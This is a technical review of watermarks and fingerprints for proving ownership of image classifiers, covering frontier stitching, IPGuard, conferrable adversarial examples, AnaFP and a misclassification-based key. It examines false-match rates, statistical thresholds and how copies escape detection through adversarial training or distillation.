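Suppose every key input fooled the source model. Let $t$ be the share that also fools an independent model, and $s$ the share on which that model repeats the source's wrong answer. The independent model's match rate is $s$ if the key labels are the source's wrong answers and $1-t$ if they are the correct answers.

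In ImageNet measurements by Liu, Chen and colleagues, GoogLeNet misclassified 95 of the 100 examples made on VGG-16. It would have matched 16 of the wrong labels and 5 of the correct ones. When the researchers kept the changes small, no more than 16 of 100 examples fooled a second network. An independent network would then match at most 16 wrong labels but at least 84 correct ones. Small changes therefore protect an independent developer from a false match with a fingerprint, but expose the developer to one with a watermark that uses correct labels.

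With only two classes, $s$ equals $t$ and the two match rates add up to one, so lowering one raises the other. With more classes, both rates can be low if the examples transfer and the models disagree about the wrong label.

### Frontier stitching

Le Merrer and colleagues' watermark, frontier stitching, uses correct key labels. They chose adversarial examples partly because such examples tend to fool many models, which they expected would keep false matches rare.

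1. The owner applies the fast gradient sign method to labelled images, using the source model's gradients and a fixed budget $\varepsilon$.
2. From the results, the owner picks 50 images that the source classified correctly before the change and misclassifies after it. Le Merrer and colleagues call these true adversaries.
3. The owner picks another 50 that the source still classifies correctly after the change, called false adversaries.
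4. The owner records the correct class of all 100 as the key labels and fine-tunes the source until it returns every one of them. The result is the marked model.
5. To check a suspect model, the owner sends it the 100 inputs and counts the mismatches. Fewer than 42 mismatches means that the suspect comes from the marked model.

Without the false adversaries, correcting the 50 errors might shift the decision boundary a long way and make the model less accurate elsewhere. But including them also makes the key easier for an independent model to match. The source classified these 50 images correctly before any fine-tuning, and another accurate model may well do the same.

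Suppose an independent model correctly classifies all 50 keys that are not true adversaries. It needs at least 42 mismatches to avoid a false match, and these can only come from the 50 true adversaries, so at least 84% of those must transfer to it. If only 41 do, the model has 59 matches and the owner declares it a copy. Even perfect transfer would produce 50 mismatches, only eight more than it needs.

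A false adversary can fool an independent model even though it did not fool the source, which makes the requirement less strict. If the independent model misclassifies five of the false adversaries, 37 of the true ones (74%) are enough. Both figures are high for a single-step attack. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, the single-step attack on ResNet-50 produced an average error rate of 28.5% in other networks, though on a different task and with smaller perturbations than Le Merrer and colleagues recommend.

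### The test on handwritten digits

Le Merrer and colleagues tested for false matches on MNIST with a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network, which feeds part of its output back into itself. They marked a network of each kind using keys of 100 inputs, then sent the keys to newly trained, unmarked networks of all three kinds, which gives nine pairings. They repeated the test at perturbation budgets of 0.025, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

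False matches occurred in some pairings at budgets of 0.025 and 0.1, but in none at 0.5. Le Merrer and colleagues conclude that an owner should choose a large budget, so that the key inputs are strong enough to make an unmarked network fail.

This is expected, given how the budget affects transfer. Shumailov and colleagues found that single-step examples at a budget of 0.06 produced an error rate of only 4% in a second small MNIST network. A network that made errors at that rate on a frontier-stitching key would have about 96 matches.

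The larger budget reduces the accuracy of the owner's model only slightly. Marking with 100 inputs at a budget of 0.25 reduced the fully connected network's accuracy by 0.8% on average and hardly affected the recurrent network's. In a separate test of the convolutional network with 20-input keys, Le Merrer and colleagues saw no clear trend towards greater accuracy losses at higher budgets. But at a budget of 0.5, a pixel can change by half the range from black to white. Anyone who inspected the queries would notice such images and could answer them differently from ordinary ones.

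The owner could also keep a small budget and tolerate fewer mismatches, but would then miss more copies. Le Merrer and colleagues fine-tuned marked networks on 1,000 new adversarial examples, as a thief might to overwrite the watermark. The copies of the recurrent network then had 37 mismatches on average, and the check still recognised 88% of them. If the owner tolerated only 30 mismatches, the check would miss most of these copies. Pruning half the weights of the recurrent network caused 60 mismatches, and the check recognised none of the pruned copies, although their accuracy was still 98.7%. For this kind of network, no threshold would both catch most derived models and leave a wide margin against matching independent ones.

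The experiment used one easy task and three network designs. It shows that false matches occur and that a larger budget can remove them, but not how large a budget a harder task would need.

### Who controls the transfer rate

In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) call frontier stitching promising but object that it depends heavily on transfer. They point out that nobody knew when adversarial examples transfer or whether a defence could reduce transfer. They were proposing a rival watermark and did not test the objection, but the results on MNIST support it, since whether an unmarked network matched depended on the budget and the pairing.

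Later research has identified many of those conditions. The owner controls some of them, such as the attack and the budget, but not how other developers train their models. The objection still applies to training, because a developer can lower the transfer rate without having seen the owner's model.

Adversarial training is the clearest case. In *SoK*, which re-tested eleven watermarks, Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021) noted that adversarial training alone can raise an unmarked model's match rate on a frontier-stitching key. The watermark's owner would then mistake the model's robustness for evidence of copying.

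In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, an adversarially trained network misclassified only 22% of the transferred examples. A network with that error rate would match about 78 of 100 inputs on a key with correct labels, well over the 59 that frontier stitching requires, but could match at most 22 on a fingerprint made from the same images. Making a classifier more robust therefore makes it less likely to match an ordinary fingerprint and more likely to match a watermark that uses correct labels.

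Adi and colleagues avoid the dependence on transfer by building their watermark from 100 abstract pictures with randomly assigned labels instead of adversarial examples. An unmarked model gave the assigned label for 7% of the pictures when trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 1% when trained on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred. Random guessing would give 10% and 1%.

### The coin-flip assumption

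The limit of 42 mismatches comes from an assumption about how independent models behave. Le Merrer and colleagues reason that each key input lies so close to the decision boundary that only two classes are plausible there, and that an unmarked model picks the key label with a probability of one half. They treat the 100 answers as 100 separate coin flips. An assumption of this kind about the innocent case is called a null model. Under it, the probability that an independent model has at most $z$ mismatches on a key of $N$ inputs is

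$$P(Z \le z) = \frac{1}{2^N}\sum_{i=0}^{z}\binom{N}{i}$$

The binomial coefficient counts the ways to choose which $i$ inputs mismatch. Le Merrer and colleagues want this probability to be below 5%, and give a tolerance of 42 mismatches for 100 inputs and 6 for 20 inputs.

| Key length | Mismatches allowed | Matches needed | Probability that a coin-flipping model passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | At most 41 | 59 | 4.4% |
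| 100 | At most 42 | 58 | 6.7% |
| 20 | At most 5 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 20 | At most 6 | 14 | 5.8% |

Le Merrer and colleagues describe the tolerance of 42 as the maximum number of errors allowed, but allowing 42 errors would break their own 5% limit. Their algorithm accepts a suspect model only when it has fewer than 42 mismatches. The stated values are correct only for the algorithm's rule, so an owner who followed the verbal description would accept more false matches than intended.

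The 4.4% is the chance that one coin-flipping model passes, not the chance that a model which passed is innocent. Suppose an owner checks 100 services, of which five run copies and 95 run independent models, and all five copies pass. About four of the independent models would also pass, so almost half of the owner's nine accusations would be wrong. A 5% threshold is lenient for an accusation of theft, even if the null model is right.

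Frontier stitching also gives a reason to doubt the coin-flip null model. If every true adversary transfers and no false adversary does, an independent model has exactly 50 matches. This equals the average under the null model, but it results from how the owner built the key rather than from chance, because the independent model gets one half of the key right and the other half wrong. A modest change in the transfer rate moves the total past 59.

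### Thresholds from other assumptions and from measurement

Another common null model assumes that an independent model picks each of $m$ classes equally often. Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, use it to calculate how confident an owner can be in a watermark made from unrelated images. The probability that an independent model has at least $k$ matches is then

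$$P(\text{at least } k \text{ matches}) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-k}\binom{N}{i}\left(\frac{m-1}{m}\right)^{i}\left(\frac{1}{m}\right)^{N-i}$$

With 100 inputs and ten classes, the probability of at least 16 matches by chance is 4%. With a thousand classes, the probability of at least two is 0.5%. The four independent networks in the VGG-16 example had 15 to 19 matches each, so a threshold of two matches would count all of them as copies.

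The same null model is sound for the random labels of Adi and colleagues. An independent model may have strong habits, such as calling every abstract picture with wavy lines a snake, and other models may share them. This makes no difference to the calculation, because the owner drew each label at random, and each draw has a chance of one in $m$ of agreeing with whatever the model answers. The randomness comes from the draw and not from the model. An owner who reads key labels off adversarial examples has made no such draw, so the models' habits determine the match rate. (The argument also assumes an honest draw, made without testing the labels on the suspect model first.)

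Lukas and colleagues therefore estimated thresholds by experiment. For each watermark they generated 100 keys of 100 inputs and sent them to unmarked networks, 30 for CIFAR-10 and 20 for ImageNet. They fitted a normal distribution to the match rates and set the threshold so that 5% of the distribution lay above it.

| Watermark | CIFAR-10 threshold | ImageNet threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels (Adi and colleagues) | 15.0% | 0.7% |
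| Frontier stitching | 53.3% | 71.6% |

For random labels, the thresholds are close to those expected from guessing. The same normal approximation gives 14.9% for ten classes and 0.6% for a thousand, though it is poor in the second case. With a key of 100 inputs, a single match is enough to pass a threshold of 0.7%, and a model guessing among a thousand classes has a 9.5% chance of at least one match.

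No such prediction was available for frontier stitching. The coin-flip threshold of 59% is stricter than necessary for the CIFAR-10 networks and too lenient for the ImageNet ones, where more than 5% of the fitted distribution lies above it. The exact share depends on the average match rate. If the average was 50%, as the coin-flip model assumes, about a quarter of the distribution would lie above 59%, because the measured threshold implies a standard deviation of about 13 inputs, compared with 5 for fair coins. The table gives the highest threshold among the budgets that Lukas and colleagues tried, so some frontier-stitching keys would have a lower one.

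An owner can therefore replace the null model with measurements, but has to repeat them for each task and type of key. Lukas and colleagues acknowledge that having to train many unmarked models makes this less practical.

### Why a longer key may not help

With fair coins, a longer key would make the check more reliable, since the share of heads is usually closer to one half in 1,000 flips than in 100. Under the coin-flip model, the threshold falls from 59% for a 100-input key to 52.7%, or 527 matches, for a 1,000-input key. The next table shows how many independent models would pass if they matched each input with a probability other than one half.

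| Actual probability of a match per input | Pass with 100 inputs (59 matches needed) | Pass with 1,000 inputs (527 matches needed) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.01% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4.4% | 4.7% |
| 0.55 | 24% | 93% |
| 0.60 | 62% | 100% |
| 0.70 | 99% | 100% |

At a match probability of 0.6, slightly above the assumed 0.5, about 62% of independent models pass the shorter check and practically all of them pass the longer one. The longer key gives a more precise measurement of each model's match rate, but the threshold is still based on the wrong assumption that independent models match with probability 0.5. The check correctly shows that a model's match probability differs from 0.5, and the owner mistakes this for evidence of copying.

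Choosing the threshold from the average match rate of real independent models avoids this mistake but ignores how those models differ. An independent model that shares the source's architecture and training data may match far more of a fingerprint than the others, across the whole key. Suppose 10% of independent models match each input with a probability of 0.7, and the other 90% with a probability of 0.2. The average is 0.25. An owner who knows only this average, and treats all answers as statistically independent, would expect almost no false matches at a threshold of 59%, even though the first group would match about 70% of the key on average.

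| Key length | Matches needed | False matches expected from the average of 0.25 | False matches with the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 0.09% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 59 | Less than one in a billion | 9.9% |
| 1,000 | 590 | Practically none | 10.0% |

As the key gets longer, it flags every member of the first group more reliably, so the rate of false matches approaches 10%. The two calculations differ because a model's answers are correlated, unlike coin flips. If a randomly chosen independent model matches on one input, the chance that it belongs to the first group rises from 10% to 28%, and the chance that it matches on the next input rises from 25% to 34%. Each further match makes another more likely.

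A longer key helps if the threshold is above the match rate of the closest independent models. At a threshold of 80%, only about 0.2% of all independent models in the example would pass a 100-input check, and almost none would pass with 1,000 inputs. This works only if derived models match more than 80% of the key, and fine-tuned or pruned copies often do not. If they do not, the owner can look for key inputs that separate copies from the closest independent models, as fingerprints designed against transfer aim to do.

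### How many independent models to test

To set such a threshold, the owner has to know how high independent models' match rates can be, but many evaluations test only a few such models. Chen, Darvish Rouhani and Koushanfar (2019), in *BlackMarks*, tested six unmarked networks for each of three tasks. Their watermark stores a string of bits in a model's answers. They divide the classes into two groups, one for 0 and one for 1, and make targeted adversarial examples that move an image from one group to the other. They then fine-tune the model to put each altered image back in its original group. As in frontier stitching, an independent model gets a bit right when the attack fails to transfer.

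One method for reducing false matches starts with ten times as many key inputs as it needs. It keeps those that the marked model answers correctly and four unmarked networks answer wrongly. This is the right filter when the key labels are the correct labels. But the four networks are the original unmarked model and three fine-tuned versions of it, so an example that fools all four may still fail to fool a network that someone else trained from scratch.

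The owner claims a model only if it gets every bit right, and none of the six networks did so on any task. Chen and colleagues conclude that false matches are rare, but one of the ImageNet networks got 49 of 50 bits right despite having a different architecture from the marked model. Random guessing would get at least 49 bits right about once in 22 trillion tries. The same network got 25% of the bits wrong on a 20-bit key and 10% wrong on a 30-bit key, so the risk of a false match can depend heavily on which key the owner generates. Only the rule that every bit must be right prevented a false match here, and that rule also lets a thief escape a claim by changing a single bit.

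The absence of false matches in a small test is weak evidence in any case. If the true rate of false matches is $q$, the probability of seeing none among $n$ independent models is $(1-q)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Independent models tested, none matching | Highest plausible rate of false matches |
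|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 120 | 2.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If 120 independent models produce no false matches, the true rate could still be about 2.5%. At that rate, an owner who checked 1,000 independent services could wrongly accuse 25 of them. Testing more keys on the same networks does not make up for having few networks. Lukas and colleagues had 2,000 results for each ImageNet watermark, from 100 keys and 20 networks. These results show a good deal about how keys vary, but if one independent network in fifty is unusually similar to the source, a set of 20 will probably contain no such network.

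The formula also assumes that the tested models are a random sample of those the owner will encounter, but researchers usually test whatever networks they can easily download or train. *Queries, Representation & Detection* (2024) compared fingerprinting benchmarks and found that they differ in how they generate pairs of models and in how easy those pairs are to tell apart, so a low rate on one benchmark may not hold on another.

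An owner who can run only a small test should therefore choose the independent models most likely to match. For a fingerprint, those are networks with the source model's architecture, trained on the same data from new starting weights. For a watermark with correct key labels, they are accurate networks, including adversarially trained ones, that resist transferred attacks.

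## Keys meant to match copies but not independent models

A key input that barely crosses the source model's decision boundary rarely matches an independent model, whose boundary usually lies elsewhere. But fine-tuning or pruning the source moves its boundary a little, and the copy may then classify the input correctly and stop matching. An input far past the boundary still matches the copy after such shifts, but it is also more likely to have crossed the boundaries of independent models, which may then give the same wrong label.

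A good key input has to lie beyond the decision boundary of every copy but not beyond that of any independent model. Tramèr and colleagues measured only small gaps between the boundaries of undefended networks, which leaves little room for such inputs.

An owner who only needs to recognise exact copies can avoid the conflict by making the test extremely specific. Sano, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Ownership Verification of DNN Models Using White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, alter an image until the source model gives one wrong class a chosen probability, such as 0.2, while the correct class stays on top. They then check whether the suspect model gives that class the same probability. Over 100 images, an identical copy of ResNet-50 returned almost exactly the chosen values. A different published version of ResNet-50 was off by about 100% of the chosen value, most likely because it gave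 the class almost no probability. The test can miss a copy that a thief has fine-tuned, because even a small change in the parameters can change the probability. It also requires a service that returns probabilities, not just labels.

### IPGuard: inputs near the boundary

Cao, Jia and Gong (2019), in *IPGuard*, looked for inputs near the classifier's decision boundary but not on it. They rejected inputs on the boundary because almost any modification to the model could change their labels, and inputs far from it because other models would label them the same way. In their view, the fast gradient sign method goes too far past the boundary. The C&W attack stays closer, but because it searches for the smallest change that works, it took about 20 minutes to find one adversarial example on an ImageNet classifier.

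A key input must be close to the boundary but can be far from the original picture, so IPGuard does not limit how much the input changes. It moves a starting input by gradient descent until the input is near the boundary, which took about 76 seconds on the same classifier.

Cao and colleagues tested IPGuard on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with six ways of modifying the source model (two kinds each of fine-tuning, retraining and compression) and dozens of unrelated classifiers. They introduced a measure that later papers call ARUC. At each decision threshold from 0 to 1, they took the share of derived models that the check matches to the source and the share of independent models that it does not match, and kept the smaller share. ARUC is the average of these values, so it is high only if a wide range of thresholds works. IPGuard did about as well as C&W on this measure and better than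 the gradient sign attacks. It recognised the modified copies and did not falsely match the unrelated classifiers.

All six modifications start from the source model's parameters. A thief who extracts a model instead trains a new network, and IPGuard is poor at detecting such copies. Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019) re-implemented IPGuard in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* and tested it on networks trained from scratch on the source model's outputs. These extracted copies matched 17.6% of the key on average, and independent models matched 16.3%. The near-boundary inputs kept false matches rare only because almost nothing except the source model matched them.

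### Adversarial examples that transfer only to copies

Lukas and colleagues looked for adversarial examples that transfer with the same wrong label to models derived from a source model but not to independent ones. They call such examples conferrable. They expected conferrable examples to exist because an extracted model learns the source model's answers, including its mistakes, while an independent model learns the correct labels.

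To score an input $x$ with key label $t$, they take a set $\mathcal{S}$ of derived models and a set $\mathcal{R}$ of independent models. $\text{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x; t)$ is the share of the models in $\mathcal{S}$ that answer $t$, and likewise for $\mathcal{R}$:

$$\text{Confer}(x; t) = \text{Transfer}(\mathcal{S}, x; t)\,\bigl(1 - \text{Transfer}(\mathcal{R}, x; t)\bigr)$$

If 90% of the derived models and 20% of the independent models label an input $t$, the input scores $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$. If 90% of each group label it $t$, it scores only 0.09.

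An attack cannot follow the gradient of a count, so the optimisation works with average outputs. It combines the average output of the derived models, $\text{Surr}(x)$, and that of the independent models into a single model, $M_E$, which gives every class a differentiable version of the score. Starting from an image $x_0$, the attack looks for an altered image $x'$ within the perturbation budget that minimises

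$$H\bigl(1, \max_t M_E(x')_t\bigr) - H\bigl(M(x_0), M(x')\bigr) + H\bigl(M(x'), \text{Surr}(x')\bigr)$$

where $M$ is the source model and $H$ is the cross-entropy, which is large when two sets of probabilities differ. The terms reward, in order, a high score for some class, a change in the source model's answer, and agreement between the source and its copies. The attack does not aim at a label chosen in advance. The owner records whatever wrong label the source gives, and balances the labels across the key.

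In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the source model was a small ResNet. Lukas and colleagues trained 18 more networks of the same design on the source's labels and another 18 on the correct labels. They kept only inputs that scored at least 0.95 on these 36 networks. One failure in either group of 18 gives a score of at most 17/18, or 0.944, so each input had to work on all 36.

Scores were lower on networks that had not been used to make the inputs. The table lists average match rates for unseen derived and independent models at the smallest and largest budgets, with the decision thresholds the researchers chose from their measurements.

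| Budget per pixel (scale from 0 to 1) | Derived models match | Independent models match | Decision threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 85% | 42% | 63% |
| 0.15 | 98% | 75% | 87% |

The larger budget helps the key survive but reduces its specificity by more, so the gap between the groups shrinks from 43 to 23 points. It also makes the queries easier to detect. The nearly perfect scores on the original 36 networks suggest that the inputs had partly overfitted to those networks, and the researchers expect a larger collection to help.

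They compared methods by the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen derived model has a higher match rate than a randomly chosen independent one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 means some threshold separates the two groups perfectly. On ten unseen models, a mix of retrained copies and independent networks, the conferrable key reached an AUC of 1.0, compared with 0.63 for IPGuard. Ten models are too few to rule out a substantial rate of false matches.

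The AUC can be 1.0 even when independent models often match the key. If every independent model matched 50% of a key and every copy matched 90%, the AUC would be 1.0 but the ARUC only 0.4, because only thresholds between 50% and 90% would work. The conferrable key resembles this case. At a budget of 0.025, independent models matched over half of it on average, although guessing among ten classes would give 10%. Lukas and colleagues found that many key inputs paired similar classes, such as cat and dog or automobile and truck, so any model that misclassifies a cat is likely to choose the key label. Independent models trained on CIFAR-10 matched much more often than those trained on CINIC, which has the same ten classes but many other images.

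Independent models still matched much of the key when there were more classes. On 100 classes of small ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 0.15, independent models of five designs matched between 34% and 61% of the key, while retrained copies of the same designs matched between 76% and 99%. The two ranges did not overlap, but an owner who had set the threshold at 50% would have wrongly accused the developer of at least one independent model.

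### Which thefts the conferrable key survived

Lukas and colleagues counted a removal attempt as successful if the copy's match rate fell below the threshold while its accuracy stayed above 85.55%, compared with 89.30% for the source. The key survived four kinds of fine-tuning, as well as pruning of up to 80% of the weights. Pruning 90% made the copy too inaccurate for the attempt to count as successful. The key also survived both retraining with other architectures and extraction attacks from earlier research.

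A thief could evade the key by labeling images with the source model and adversarially training a new network on them from scratch. At a budget of 0.025, where the threshold was 75%, such copies matched only 15% of the key. Their average accuracy was 89.75%, so the thief lost no accuracy. The key depends on the copy making the same errors as the source model on slightly altered images, and adversarial training is designed to prevent those errors.

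The thief also evaded the key through transfer learning, by taking a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 images labelled by the source. The researchers suggest that this network learns the task too quickly to pick up the source's weaknesses, since it exceeded 80% accuracy after one pass through the data. The key still matched the copy when the thief had only CINIC images.

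A key that contains no adversarial examples should be less vulnerable to adversarial training. *NaturalFinger* (Yang and Lai, 2023) uses an image generator to produce natural-looking pictures and adjusts them until eight derived models give one label and eight independent models give another. One picture shows a green bird, which one group labels a bird and the other a frog. Adversarial training reduced the match rate of copies only slightly on this key, but to zero on IPGuard's key.

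Yang and Lai tested their method on 154 networks, of which 63 were the source or derived from it and 91 were independent. They report an ARUC of 0.91, compared with 0.78 for the next best method. But they trained the two groups on separate halves of the CIFAR-10 training images, so the test included no independent models that share the source's training data, which are the ones most likely to match.

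### AnaFP: a lower and an upper limit on the distance

IPGuard and the conferrable key rely on experiments to find inputs at a suitable distance from the boundary. Yang and colleagues try to calculate the distance for each input with a method called AnaFP, which uses the network's logits, or raw class scores. The margin is the correct class's logit minus the next-highest logit.

1. The owner selects a training image that the source model classifies correctly with a large margin. This image is the anchor, $x^a$.
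2. The C&W attack finds the shortest change, $\delta^*$, that takes the anchor to the source's boundary.
3. The owner lengthens this change by a stretch factor, $\tau$, to get the key input $x^* = x^a + \tau\delta^*$, and records the source's answer as the key label.

A stretch factor of 1 leaves the input on the boundary, and a factor of 2 puts it twice as far from the anchor. The factor has to satisfy

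$$1 + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{logit}}}{c_g\,\|\delta^*\|} \;<\; \tau \;<\; \frac{m_{\min}}{2\,L_{\text{uniq}}\,\|\delta^*\|}$$

The lower limit is there so that copies still match, and the upper limit so that independent models do not.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| $\lVert\delta^*\rVert$ | Length of the shortest change that reaches the source's boundary | 0.5 |
| $c_g$ | Length of the gradient of the source's margin at the boundary, i.e. how fast the margin changes there | 4 |
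| $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ | Largest shift in any class score at the key input when someone modifies the source | 0.3 |
| $m_{\min}$ | Smallest margin of any independent model at the anchor | 6 |
| $L_{\text{uniq}}$ | Upper limit on how fast an independent model's scores change between the anchor and the key input (a local Lipschitz constant) | 3 |

For the lower limit, modifying the source can lower the key label's score by up to 0.3 and raise the original label's score by up to 0.3, so the source must favour the key label by more than 0.6. This lead grows by about 4 per unit of distance past the boundary, so the input must lie more than 0.15 past it. The boundary is 0.5 from the anchor, so the input must be more than 0.65 away, or 1.3 times the length of the shortest change.

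The upper limit comes from independent models, which score the correct class at least 6 above any other class to begin with. Over one unit of distance, the correct class's score can fall by at most 3 and another class's can rise by at most 3, so the lead lasts for at least one unit, which is 2.0 times the shortest change. Any stretch factor between 1.3 and 2.0 satisfies both conditions.

If the smallest margin is 3 instead of 6, the independent model's lead is certain to last for only half a unit. The upper limit drops to 1.0, below the lower limit of 1.3, and no stretch factor works. The owner then discards the anchor and tries another. Multiplying both limits by the length of the shortest change shows what a usable anchor needs:

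$$\|\delta^*\| + \frac{2\,\epsilon_{\text{logit}}}{c_g} \;<\; \frac{m_{\min}}{2\,L_{\text{uniq}}}$$

The distance to the source's boundary, plus an allowance for modification, must be shorter than the distance over which every independent model is certain to keep the correct label. Images with a small margin seldom qualify. In tests on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, anchors with a source margin below 2.5 produced no usable key inputs.

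The shift $\epsilon_{\text{logit}}$ depends on where the key input lies, and therefore on $\tau$. So AnaFP tries a series of values of $\tau$, keeps those that satisfy both limits, and selects the one furthest from its nearer limit. In the example, the selected value would be 1.65 if the shift stayed at 0.3.

### How well AnaFP separates the two groups

Yang and colleagues tested the method on 120 derived and 120 independent models for each task. The derived models included 20 from each of six kinds of modification. For CIFAR-10, the source model was a ResNet-18, and the independent models covered ten architectures, including ResNet-18. The table gives the AUC for CIFAR-10.

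| Derived models | AnaFP | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|
| All six kinds | 0.957 | 0.715 |
| Pruning | 1.000 | 0.999 |
| Fine-tuning | 0.979 | 0.741 |
| Adversarial training | 0.983 | 0.616 |
| Noise added to the weights, then fine-tuning | 0.978 | 0.679 |
| Pruning, then fine-tuning | 0.989 | 0.671 |
| Distillation | 0.756 | 0.559 |

The closest competitor, ADV-TRA, builds its keys from a series of adversarial examples that cross several boundaries, and had an overall AUC of 0.878. AnaFP also had the highest overall AUC on CIFAR-100 (0.893), handwritten digits (0.963) and protein classification (0.926).

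AnaFP's 0.983 after adversarial training is compatible with the failure of the conferrable key because the two tests used different kinds of stolen model. AnaFP's test updated the weights of a stolen copy, and a modified copy keeps much of the source's decision boundary. The thief in Lukas and colleagues' test trained a new network from scratch, which has to learn that boundary from the source's answers.

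Distillation also produces a new network, and AnaFP does worst in the table on distilled models. At one threshold that Yang and colleagues report, it recognised 80% of the distilled models and falsely matched 22% of the independent ones. Suppose an owner checks 100 services, of which ten run distilled copies and 90 run independent models. The owner would correctly identify eight of the copies and wrongly accuse about 20 of the independent services. On CIFAR-100 the AUC for distillation was 0.596, not far above chance. The overall AUC of 0.957 is much higher because only one in six derived models in the test was distilled.

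It is unclear whether the conferrable key handles this case better. Its AUC of 1.0 on retrained copies comes from different models and training procedures, and Yang and colleagues did not include the key among the six methods they compared with AnaFP.

### Whether the limits amount to a guarantee

In theory, a stretch factor between the two limits ensures that a key input matches every derived model and no independent one. This holds only if the constants are right for all such models, including those nobody has trained yet. Yang and colleagues estimate the constants from six derived models, made by fine-tuning and distillation, and six independent models with two architectures. The smallest margin among six models may be well above the smallest among the models an owner later encounters.

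The strict version of the method uses the worst values from the pools. It does not work even for the models in those pools, because it can leave no valid stretch factor, so the researchers use quantiles instead. With a margin quantile of 0.1, about a tenth of the pool's margins lie below the value used in the formula, and with a rate-of-change quantile of 0.9, about a tenth of the pool's rates lie above the value used. The table shows some of their settings for CIFAR-10.

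| Quantile for the margin | Quantile for the rate of change | Valid key inputs | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 | – |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | – |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 11 | 0.848 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 56 | 0.957 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 228 | 0.951 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1,158 | 0.896 |

The two strictest settings produced no key. The AUC of 0.957 came from the setting that uses medians. At that setting, about half of the pool's independent models have a smaller margin at the anchor than the formula assumes, and about half of the measured rates of change are higher than it assumes. The formula therefore does not guarantee that those models won't match the key. They may still not match, because the upper limit is cautious, but this has to be tested.

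The proof of the lower limit has two gaps. It treats the source's margin as a straight line beyond the boundary, and it compares only the key label with the original label. In a task with more than two classes, a modified copy could prefer a third label and fail to match. The upper limit is valid if its constants are correct, but it is stricter than necessary. It requires independent models to return the correct label, although a different wrong label would also avoid a match. Also, $L_{\text{uniq}}$ limits the combined change in all the scores, so one score cannot fall by the full amount while another rises by the full amount. Replacing the 2 in the upper limit with $\sqrt{2}$ would therefore still be safe, and would raise the limit in the example from 2.0 to about 2.8.

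The formula is better understood as a way to pick promising inputs, and it seems to do that well. Stretching every anchor to one of the two limits, without checking that it satisfied both, gave a lower AUC. The AUC also did not depend much on the pools. It stabilised at about six models per pool, and was still 0.912 when all the independent models in the pools had the same architecture and all the derived ones were fine-tuned copies. The evidence for AnaFP comes more from these experiments, which its inventors ran themselves, than from the derivation.

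### Ordinary mistakes as a key

*Queries, Representation & Detection* proposes a much simpler key that needs no adversarial examples. It uses ordinary images that the source model misclassifies, with the model's wrong answers as key labels. The paper calls this the Anna Karenina heuristic, after Tolstoy's remark that happy families are all alike while each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way. The hope is that accurate models, which agree when they are right, make different mistakes.

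An exact copy matches every input. For an independent model, one can work out a minimum rate of disagreement. Let $\alpha$ be the source's accuracy, $\alpha'$ the independent model's accuracy, and $\delta$ the share of all ordinary images on which the two give different labels. When the source is right and the models disagree, the independent model must be wrong, which happens on at most $1-\alpha'$ of the images. The rest of the disagreement must fall on images that the source gets wrong, and these make up $1-\alpha$ of the total. The share of the source's mistakes that the independent model does not repeat is therefore at least

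$$\frac{\delta - (1-\alpha')}{1-\alpha}$$

Suppose the source is 90% accurate, the independent model is 95% accurate, and they disagree on 11% of images. The independent model then gives a different answer on at least $(0.11-0.05)/0.10$, or 60%, of the key, compared with about 11% of randomly chosen images. If the independent model is 85% accurate and the two disagree on 14% of images, the formula gives a negative lower bound, which is uninformative.

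The researchers suggest repeating the test on several images and taking a majority vote. This protects an independent model that repeats fewer than half of the source's mistakes, as in the 60% case. If the model repeats more than half, a longer key makes a false match more likely. This could happen, for example, if the owner's test data contains wrong labels. When the "mistake" is really a correct answer to a mislabelled image, every accurate model will share it.

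The heuristic is simple, but it did as well as the best existing fingerprints on SACBench and on one of two tasks in ModelReuse, and better than them on the other task. Both benchmarks are public collections of model pairs. Fingerprints were compared by the share of derived models they recognised at a threshold that allows 5% false matches. Misclassified images also make good starting points for adversarial examples, and using them improved some existing fingerprints by around 10 percentage points.

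*Queries, Representation & Detection* concludes that the field needs harder benchmarks, since a complicated method may look successful only because the independent models in the test are easy to tell apart from the source. The CIFAR-10 test by Yang and colleagues seems to be harder. The heuristic had an AUC of 0.723 there, about the same as IPGuard and far below AnaFP. On CIFAR-100 it had an AUC of 0.802, against 0.725 for IPGuard. It took 20 seconds to make a key for a ResNet-18, compared with 33 minutes for AnaFP, so it is a quick way to check whether a more elaborate fingerprint is worth having.

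### Shared data, shared base models and distilled students

Some independent models resemble the source, and some models derived from it resemble it only faintly, so both kinds are hard to classify. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested several ownership checks on such models in *Holmes*. One of them, dataset inference, measures how much images have to change before a model gives each of the other labels, rather than counting matching labels. It looks for signs that the suspect model fits the owner's private training images better than public ones.

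They split the CIFAR-10 training images into two non-overlapping halves, then fine-tuned a VGG-16 on one half and a ResNet-18 on the other, both pretrained on ImageNet. Neither model was a copy of the other, but dataset inference flagged each as stolen from the other. The test flags a model when the p-value, the probability of such strong evidence if the suspect were innocent, is below 0.01. Here the p-values were $10^{-28}$ and $10^{-48}$. The test even flagged a VGG-16 that had been fine-tuned on noisy images and was only 63.5% accurate.

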